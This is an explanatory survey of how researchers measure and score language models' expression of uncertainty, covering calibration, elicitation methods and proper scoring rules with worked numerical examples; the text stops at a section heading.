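# Scoring how well a language model communicates its uncertainty

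## What an evaluator could mean by good uncertainty communication

Language models tend to state wrong answers to factual questions as confidently as right ones. Uncertainty communication is anything in a model's output that lets a reader judge how much to rely on it, such as a percentage, a phrase like "I think", a refusal to answer, or a warning that the evidence is thin. Researchers and developers now score models on it, but the scores differ considerably in what they measure, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

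Suppose an evaluator asks a model, "In which year did the Suez Canal open?" The right answer is 1869. The model could reply "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", "I think it was 1869, but I'm not certain", "1869, and I'm 70% sure", or "I don't know". The evaluator has to decide which reply is best.

Ordinary accuracy grading is little help in judging how well a model communicates uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for an automatic grader of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Under these instructions, the grader marks a right answer correct and a wrong answer incorrect, whether the model states the answer flatly, hedges it or gives it 70% confidence. Only "I don't know" falls into a separate category, "not attempted".

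An evaluator needs more information to rank the replies. Suppose they ask the model the question twenty more times and it answers 1869 every time. The hedge then understates how settled the answer is. If half the repeats give 1859, the year the digging began, the flat assertion is right but doesn't show that the model gives the wrong year half the time. The ranking also depends on the reader. Some people take "I think" as politeness and don't notice any doubt. Readers also need different levels of certainty: a quiz contestant would go with 70%, but a mason about to carve the date on a plaque would look it up.

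### Four quantities and a decision

The example involves four separate quantities. The first is whether the answer is true. *Internal confidence* is evaluators' estimate of how sure the model is, based on its token probabilities or on how consistently it answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *Stated confidence* is the certainty the output expresses, as a number or in words. *Perceived confidence* is how sure a reader thinks the model is after reading the answer.

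These come apart easily. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate their method with a multiple-choice question on which the model gives option C a probability of 0.46. A reader who sees only the model's explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95. The correct answer is A. (Strictly, they ask for the reader's own probability that the answer is correct, a close relative of perceived confidence.)

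A model's stated confidence also depends on the format an evaluator asks for. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles about an object hidden in one of several boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left the location open. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these when it could say "might", in 27% when it could say "I don't know" instead, and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The 80% is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the score alone, with no answer before it, so it is not obvious what a 5 expresses confidence in. Still, an evaluator who tried only one format would have judged the model very differently depending on which one they chose.

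A percentage states a confidence level directly, but readers have to interpret a hedge. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) therefore had native speakers of seven languages mark the range of confidence that each phrase conveyed, then combined the ranges into a distribution for that phrase. When a model expresses confidence in words, its stated confidence is thus an average of the confidence perceived by a group of raters, and a particular reader's interpretation may be far from that average.

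Each family of measures compares a different pair of quantities, and what the reader does next is a fifth thing that can be compared. Suppose a model answers "It was very probably 1859", which raters on average interpret as 90% sure, and it gives 1859 in nine of ten repeats of the question. One wary reader interprets the answer as only 60% sure and looks up the date.

| Family of measures | What it compares | Verdict on this reply |
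|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answer with truth | Wrong |
| Calibration, discrimination, scoring rules | Confidence with truth | Bad: 90% on a false answer |
| Faithfulness | Stated with internal confidence | Perfect: 90% and 90% |
| Comprehension | Perceived with stated confidence | Poor: 60% and 90% |
| Reliance | Reader's action with truth | Good: the reader checked |

### The basic terms in small numbers

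*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model states 70% confidence in each of twenty answers and fourteen are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only ten are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right six times in ten. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four errors. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. If it gives 55% to each of six right answers and 50% to each of four wrong ones, its confidence separates the two groups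 completely, but both percentages are far from the groups' actual accuracies of 100% and 0%.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that signals doubt about a claim, and an *abstention* is a reply that declines to answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It abstains on 10 and answers 90, getting 72 right and 18 wrong. It hedges 15 of its answers, and 9 of those are wrong. If we treat each hedge as a warning, *warning precision* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, 9 of 15 or 60%. *Warning recall* is the share of wrong answers that are hedged, 9 of 18 or 50%. If the model hedged all 90 answers, its recall would rise to 100%, but its precision would fall to 20%, the error rate across those answers.

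The meaning of precision and recall depends on what is being counted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, likens the share of all questions answered correctly (72% here) to recall and the share of attempted questions answered correctly (80%) to precision. Both are calculated from correct answers, without regard to hedging. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use recall to mean the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

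The word "hedging" is also used inconsistently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions a model did not attempt. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, to include "communicating uncertainty or caveats". A judge following their definition might count "I think it was 1869, but I'm not certain" as an abstention, while a SimpleQA grader would count it as a correct answer. Two published rates with the same name may therefore not be comparable.

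### Four standards

**Matching the truth.** Readers want to know whether a claim is right, and anyone with an answer key can check confidence against it without access to the model's internals. Research on stated confidence began with this standard. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example paired GPT-3's own answer with a confidence label, set to how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right. They then tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, its stated percentages had a mean squared error of 22.0, where lower is better. Always giving one fixed probability scored 34.1, and GPT-3's token probabilities scored 37.4. On multiplication and division, the stated percentages did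 about as well as the fixed probability (15.5 against 15.3), and the token probabilities did best at 10.4. The researchers knew of no earlier model that had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language.

An experiment in their appendix shows that the standard leaves out whether a reader can understand the confidence a model states. In one version, the model had to choose among five labels instead of giving a percentage. The labels first ran from "lowest" to "highest", and were then replaced with the names john, sam, matt, dan and tom. The names worked very slightly better. A grader who knows the code can convert "Confidence: sam" into a probability and find it well calibrated, but a reader who doesn't know the code learns nothing from it.

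Good uncertainty communication could mean that a model's wording **matches its own confidence**. Lin and colleagues also noted that a calibrated model can still be dishonest in a sense, since it could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it, whether or not the answer is true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this match "faithful calibration" and distinguishes it from traditional calibration, which depends on external judgments of factuality.

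The case for faithfulness is that a model can achieve it. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models lack any signal that cleanly separates their true answers from their false ones, so they cannot hedge on exactly their errors. But a model can report its own inconsistency for each answer. The drawback is that a model passes even if it consistently gives a wrong answer and states it firmly. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to better training data and more knowledge.

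Good uncertainty communication could mean that the reader understands how confident the model says it is. Even if that confidence matches the truth or the model's internals, it doesn't help a reader who misunderstands it. Misunderstanding is likely when the model expresses confidence in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame, and a reader who knows this may discount a model's hedges as politeness.

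Good uncertainty communication could mean helping readers make better decisions, by leading them to accept right answers and check wrong ones. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) partly adopts this standard by calling a model calibrated if its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts on related questions. This still scores forecasts against the truth, but uses the reader's forecasts instead of the model's. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, all with the stated aim of helping users decide, and argues that the usual metrics have little relation to how useful the estimates are to those users. But decisions depend on the stakes, so a result for quiz contestants may not hold for masons.

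None of these is the same as what users like. Yona and colleagues consider the objection that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They reply that a model can flag only the uncertain part of an answer, such as a date or a line of code, and state the rest plainly. This seems right for long answers but does not help much with a one-line reply.

### Why the model might be unsure

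All four standards can treat confidence as a single number, which leaves out the reason for the doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates missing knowledge, where the question has one right answer and the model lacks it, from ambiguous questions and questions with several valid answers. A model that lacks the answer should abstain or look it up, but if the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5mg/kg and does not mention the dog's weight. A question with several valid answers, such as a request to name a desert animal, calls for no doubt, but the model's answers will vary when the question is repeated, and a consistency measure will count that variation as uncertainty.

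The study tested 16 ways of estimating confidence on five models, using 539 questions in three matched versions. All 16 methods got worse at ranking good answers above bad ones when the questions added another source of uncertainty to missing knowledge. The method that got worse by the most was asking the model to give its confidence as a number. Its score fell from 0.61 to 0.26 when questions had several valid answers, on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is ideal.

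Some uncertainty would remain however much a model knew. Devic and colleagues mention two patients with identical symptoms, one with flu and one with allergies, whom no doctor could tell apart from the symptoms alone. Here a good answer gives a middling probability as its actual estimate. Checking that probability is hard because each case has only one outcome. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this in *ProbabilityBench* by using simulated cases whose exact probabilities they can compute. One memo describes a company with a 12.3% chance of default within the year. A model that said 12% would be right even if the company defaulted. Real benchmarks rarely test for this kind of uncertainty. Of the 22 that Devic and colleagues examined, only one deliberately included irreducible uncertainty, and it came from ambiguous wording rather than an unsettled fact.

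Models have trouble identifying why they cannot answer a question. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models either answer a question or say whether the question or their own limits prevented an answer. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 72% for recognising flawed questions and 29% for recognising its own limits. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can identify an ambiguous question when asked to, but otherwise do not point out the ambiguity. A score that accepts any expression of doubt would give equal credit to "I do not recall" and "it depends what you mean", though only the second indicates that the user should rephrase.

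### What has changed since 2022

Ulmer and colleagues counted 53 publications on verbalised uncertainty since 2022 and found that most still prompt the model for a number. The work on wording started instead from how models answer when nobody asks about their uncertainty. In 2024, Yona and colleagues gave five models a plain instruction to answer, and none of them hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers disagreed.

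Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that such training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more accurate on mathematics than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, against 84.8% for the ordinary version. When it failed, it either said the question was faulty or gave a confident wrong answer.

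The evidence on faithfulness conflicts. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, but *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers seven models and five datasets, found no gain from reasoning training alone. Part of the disagreement may come from how faithfulness is measured. That study estimated internal confidence in three ways and got different faithfulness results for the same reasoning texts, so "the model's own confidence" may not be a single quantity that an evaluator can measure directly.

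## Obtaining the model's confidence

Evaluators commonly obtain a model's confidence in five ways, which can give different figures for the same answer. Three measure stated confidence: asking the model for its confidence as a number, asking it for probabilities across several candidate answers, and looking for hedges in an ordinary reply. The other two estimate internal confidence. Evaluators can read the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or word fragment) it could write next, or ask the question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree.

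| Route | Access needed | Cost per question | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | Text replies | One call, or two if the request follows the answer | The same few high numbers for right and wrong answers |
| Ask for a distribution | Text replies | One longer call | Poor results when the model has no rival answers to list |
| Read token probabilities | Token probabilities, which many commercial models hide | One call | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about the answer |
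| Sample repeated answers | Text replies | Often 5 to 10 calls, plus comparing the answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Read unrequested hedges | Text replies | One call, plus labelling the reply | Few hedges, with a weak link to errors |

### Asking for a number

A simple prompt is "In which year did the Suez Canal open? Give your best answer, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right." The reply might be "1869, 85". Alternatively, the evaluator can ask the question alone and request the number in a second message. This requires another call, but the request cannot affect the answer because the model has already written it.

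The evaluator can also ask for the model's confidence before it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether its particular answer is right. A model might reasonably give 40% before attempting a long multiplication and 95% after checking its result.

In 2023, asking a model to state its confidence as a number looked clearly better than the alternatives. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested five chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on three sets of factual questions. Asking for confidence often cut expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by about half compared with using the models' own answer probabilities. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.068. On science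 questions, asking for a single number barely helped (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the error to 0.065. Claude 1's calibration on science questions got worse when it was asked for a number.

Many of the models did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the baseline in these comparisons from ten sampled answers to each question. They were therefore comparing the number a model stated with the agreement among its repeated answers.

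Reasoning models still tend to state confidence that is too high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale along with right ones. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration. Its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

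Commercial models' confidence scores cluster in the same way. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 more often than any other number and was right on 85% of those questions.

Stated confidence can still rank answers usefully, but how well depends on the test. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.88 on Dai and Wang's three benchmarks. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) pooled answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks selected to include plenty of errors. There, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 and a calibration error of 0.30. The two studies used different models as well as different questions, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

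### Asking for a distribution

A model can state its confidence in one answer without considering any others. To prevent this, an evaluator can write: "List every year in which the Suez Canal might have opened, with a probability for each. Include 'None of the above', and make the probabilities add up to 1." Suppose the model gives 0.55 to 1869, 0.35 to 1859 and 0.10 to "None of the above". The evaluator takes 1869 as the answer and 0.55 as the confidence.

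*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares this prompt with a request for a single number. Asking for the distribution reduced GPT-4.1's calibration error from 0.263 to 0.136 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.277 to 0.100 on open ones. Its AUROC improved too. The "None of the above" option matters for open questions, where a model can't list every possible answer. Removing it raised a small Qwen3 model's error from 0.331 to 0.501.

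Mathematics was an exception. On olympiad problems, the same small model's AUROC was 0.741 when it gave a single number and 0.653 when it gave a distribution. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that a model working through a proof or calculation arrives at one result and has no plausible alternatives to compare it with. The distribution prompt also lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, so an evaluator who used it here would be measuring confidence in answers that the model would not otherwise have given.

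### Reading token probabilities

Reading confidence from token probabilities is easiest with multiple-choice questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, end their prompt with "Answer : Option (", so that the next token should be a letter. They then calculate each letter's probability by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that can represent it, such as "B" with and without a leading space.

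Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.70 and the other three options 0.10 each. The evaluator can use 0.70 as the confidence in A, or summarise the whole spread. Yax and colleagues do the latter with a measure they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities. H is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely, so consistency is 1 for complete certainty and 0 for an even spread. In this example it is 0.32.

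Free text is harder, because a model can give the same answer in many ways. "1869" and "It opened in 1869" are different strings of tokens, so the probability of the answer is split between them. One solution is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "True". Another is to measure the model's uncertainty at each token, using the entropy of its predicted distribution. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and maximum of these entropies into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score detected errors from a single pass about as well as methods that need several samples.

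An evaluator can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities only if the developer provides them, and Hayes and colleagues note that developers of recent commercial models increasingly hide them. These probabilities can also be misleading for reasoning models. Such a model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final response, so the answer's tokens can have probabilities near 1 even if another run would have reached a different answer.

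### Sampling repeated answers

The evaluator sends the same question several times, in separate conversations, with the temperature above zero. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) They then group the answers by meaning, usually by having a second model check whether each of two answers implies the other (mutual entailment). "1869" and "The canal opened in 1869" go in one group, and "1859" goes in another.

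The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers in the largest group. *Semantic entropy* uses the shares of all the groups, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets out:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If six of ten answers give 1869, three give 1859 and one gives 1870, agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 0.90. Dividing by log 10, the highest value that ten answers allow, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.39. Higher values mean more doubt.

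Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models, since every answer needs its own chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra compute is worthwhile, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and allowing up to 60,000 tokens per run. When they ran a question more than once, they averaged the stated confidence from the runs that gave the most common answer. The table gives average AUROC.

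| Subject | Stated number, 1 run | Agreement, 2 runs | Stated number, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

A stated number from one run did better than agreement between two runs, and a simple average of the two signals from two runs did better than either signal alone from eight. There were exceptions, such as law questions, where agreement between two runs (0.614) did better than one stated number (0.574). Stated numbers also compared well with agreement in Tian and colleagues' 2023 work, but their main result concerned calibration, whereas AUROC only tests ranking. A model can rank its answers well while giving numbers that are all too high.

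### Why a consistent error looks like knowledge

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed their method at what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. A model that makes up a date will probably make up a different one next time, but a model that has learned the wrong date will repeat it, so agreement among its answers will be high.

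*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) examined wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two datasets, against 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Such low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse on repeated errors, which is more surprising. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on repeated errors and between 0.67 and 0.85 on the others. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors are likely to make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

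Training may help a model predict its own accuracy. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how much probability they would put on the correct option. Before training, the models' stated numbers had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on question categories held out of training. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the researchers asked for a number in text before training but took the estimate from the model's internal activations afterward.

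Whether the models' estimates tracked their accuracy or their output consistency depended on how close the test was to the training data. After Qwen3.5-9B trained on other kinds of arithmetic, its estimates for easy multiplications correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99). After it trained on medical questions, its estimates on new medical topics correlated more strongly with its output consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also gave estimates that tracked consistency on questions about medicine or general science.

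Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.95 and options A, C and D probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Its output consistency is 0.82 regardless of which option is correct. An estimate that tracks consistency will therefore be high whether the correct answer is B or A, even though the model gave A a probability of only 0.02.

Yax and colleagues attribute this to a model having no direct access to the truth. Its training text contains false claims, and it may learn a false claim as firmly as a true one, with the same internal signal for both. On familiar topics it can learn where it tends to fail, much as an outside observer could from its test results, but that knowledge doesn't transfer far beyond those topics. The models they tested were small and answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

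An evaluator should therefore treat high internal confidence as evidence that an answer is stable, not that it is true. Another model can help check whether it is true. Llama 3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence on the same test. The second model's confidence is useful for catching errors, but it does not measure how well the first model communicates its own uncertainty.

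### What an ordinary user sees

Most users never ask for a probability. To find out what they see, an evaluator has to send only the question, worded as a user would, and have people or another model mark any hedges in the reply. If the developer displays the model's reasoning, the evaluator should mark hedges there separately, since a user may read only the answer.

Hedges in reasoning have predicted errors only weakly. Del and colleagues had a model read each chain of reasoning and judge confidence from its hedges and expressions of certainty. This did worst of the six methods they compared for obtaining a confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.68 in mathematics against 0.74 for the best. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared responses to the same question and found that acknowledging uncertainty was almost unrelated to correctness in reasoning models (+0.01) and slightly negatively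 related in ordinary chat models (−0.09).

Confidence given on request can be much more informative than the reply a user gets. A model might say "The Suez Canal opened in 1859" without qualification, then put its confidence at 60% when asked. It can express doubt, but it expressed none to the user. This is a real risk, since Yona and colleagues found no hedging at all when models were simply told to answer. Asking for confidence can also change what is being measured, as Mazzaccara and colleagues found with different answer formats in their puzzle study.

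To measure both the confidence a reply expresses and the confidence the model reports when asked, an evaluator can save the plain reply first and then ask for a number in a follow-up message. The number then refers to the answer the user would have seen, and any difference between the two measures is doubt that the model can report but left out of its reply.

### Asking what the model is unsure about

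*Diagnostic Uncertainty* proposes that models describe their doubts in free-form language, such as "I don't know how to find the length of side AB", so that users can see what to check, which they can't from a percentage or "I think". The paper treats a model as uncertain about something if the model's responses improve significantly when it is given that information, and if the gap is the earliest one in its reasoning.

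The evaluator asks the model what it is unsure about, supplies the missing information, and runs the question again to see whether accuracy rises and the answers vary less. Models have been trained to describe their uncertainty in a way that passes this test. Supplying the missing information listed in their descriptions led to 8% higher accuracy, and a 20% larger reduction in the entropy of the answers, than doing the same with descriptions from prompting alone.

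The procedure needs only text replies, but it takes a lot of work because someone has to provide correct information for each description. It can also mislead, since a good hint may improve an answer whether or not the model was unsure about that point. A fair comparison would include equally helpful hints about other steps.

### How wording, scale and settings change the result

Del and colleagues compared two wordings of the request for confidence, a plain one and one that told the model to reflect on its certainty as it reasoned. The plain request did better in mathematics (0.732 against 0.694), and the reflective one did slightly better in the humanities (0.714 against 0.700). The timing of the request can matter more. When Tian and colleagues used a second message to ask ChatGPT for its confidence, instead of asking for it with the answer, calibration error on trivia questions rose from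 0.068 to 0.131.

**Scale.** On a scale from 0 to 100, the models in Dai and Wang's study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model, as measured by a ratio that is 1 when confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. For GPT-5.2, the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Starting the scale at 60 instead of 0 lowered it to 0.69, because the model kept its numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's replies fell well outside the limits.

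**Sampling settings.** A model repeats itself more at low temperature, so 90% agreement at the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used is weaker evidence of confidence than 90% agreement at 1.0. The confidence numbers that a model states seem less sensitive to temperature. At a temperature of 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's numbers were still multiples of five, and the advantage of the shorter scale was unchanged. The number of runs limits the precision of the agreement score, since two runs can only give 50% or 100%.

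### What to record

For another evaluator to repeat the elicitation, the record should include:

- the exact model version, the date, and any setting for how long the model reasons;
- every prompt in full, including any system prompt, and whether the request for confidence came before, with or after the answer;
- the confidence scale and the words attached to its ends;
- the temperature, other sampling settings, token limit and number of runs;
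- the method of grouping answers by meaning, and which answer the confidence refers to, such as the most common one or a separate answer at temperature zero;
- the rule for extracting the number, and the treatment of refusals and malformed replies, which Del and colleagues discard if they break the required format, while Hayes and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers;
- the raw replies, with a count of how often each confidence value occurs.

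The raw replies are especially important for commercial models, because developers withdraw these models. Claude 1 was already obsolete when Tian and colleagues published their results for it.

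## Scoring stated probabilities against correct answers

Evaluators commonly use four scores to compare a model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is right. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i as a fraction from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

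Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. With 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81.

The *logarithmic score* uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be the case:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

A lower score is again better. The two scores differ most at extreme confidence levels. A wrong answer gets a Brier score of at most 1, but its logarithmic score is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave some wrong answers a confidence of 100 in Dai and Wang's study, would have an infinite logarithmic score. An evaluator therefore has to cap the confidence at, say, 99% or 99.9%, and the result can depend heavily on the cap.

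*Expected calibration error* (ECE) needs groups of answers. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence pₖ with its accuracy aₖ:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. Some benchmarks use a root-mean-square (RMS) version, √[Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)²], which gives more weight to large gaps.

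*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If there are R right answers and E wrong ones, and the right answer has the higher confidence in W of the possible pairs and ties in T of them, then:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × E)

### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports p. The expected Brier score is

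q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a model reports probability p for an answer that has probability q of being correct, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If q is 0.7, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25 and reporting 100% gives 0.30. The logarithmic score is also proper, since the slope of its expected value is (p − q) / [p(1 − p)], which is zero only at p = q.

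A small change to the formula can remove this property. If the evaluator averaged the plain distance |p − y| instead of its square, the same model would have a better expected score for reporting 100% (0.30) than for reporting 70% (0.42). Training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

Neither ECE nor AUROC is a proper scoring rule. A model can bring its ECE to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even if it could have given more informative confidences for individual answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so inflating all of them without changing their order leaves the score unchanged.

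### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right.

- Model A gives every answer 0.6.
- Model B gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right.
- Model C divides its answers into the same two groups as B but gives them 0.99 and 0.6.

| Model | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
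| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.468 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.632 | 0.81 |

B's answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them. Another 750 are ties (45 × 5 at 0.9 and 15 × 35 at 0.3), which count as half each and add 375. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400, so B's AUROC is 0.81. C's confidences put the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is the same.

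No single column describes all three models. ECE is the same for A and B, though only B's confidence helps to find the errors. AUROC is the same for B and C, though C assigns 60% confidence to answers that are right 30% of the time. The Brier and logarithmic scores both rank B first, C second and A last, but they don't show that C ranks below B because its probabilities are miscalibrated, while A is last because its probabilities don't help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

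Even that order could shift with a small change in C's stated probabilities. If C said 0.999 instead of 0.99, its Brier score would rise only from 0.199 to 0.200, but five wrong answers would raise its logarithmic score from 0.632 to 0.743, which is worse than A's.

The Brier score becomes more informative when the evaluator splits it into three terms, where ā is the overall accuracy:

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

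The first term measures miscalibration. The second, *resolution*, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. Higher resolution lowers the score. The third term depends only on the base rate, the share of answers that are right. The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, as they do here.

| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier |
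|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.199 |

Model A is the *constant base-rate forecaster*. It has no idea which of its answers are right, so its score is a natural baseline, and a model that scores worse would have done better to repeat one number. (The fixed probability in Lin and colleagues' tests of GPT-3 plays this part.)

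C is easier to repair than A. An evaluator who has seen the results can turn C into B by replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.3, but no such substitution helps with A. However, the correction comes from one set of questions and may not hold on another. In the review by Devic and colleagues, nearly half of the methods that learn from labelled examples were not tested on questions unlike the ones they learned from.

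A reader who uses the stated probabilities as they are gets no benefit from that repair. If they accept every answer with a confidence above 50%, they accept all 100 answers from A or C, including 40 errors. They accept only 50 from B, including 5 errors. For this reader, C is no better than A, despite its better Brier score.

### Where the scores mislead

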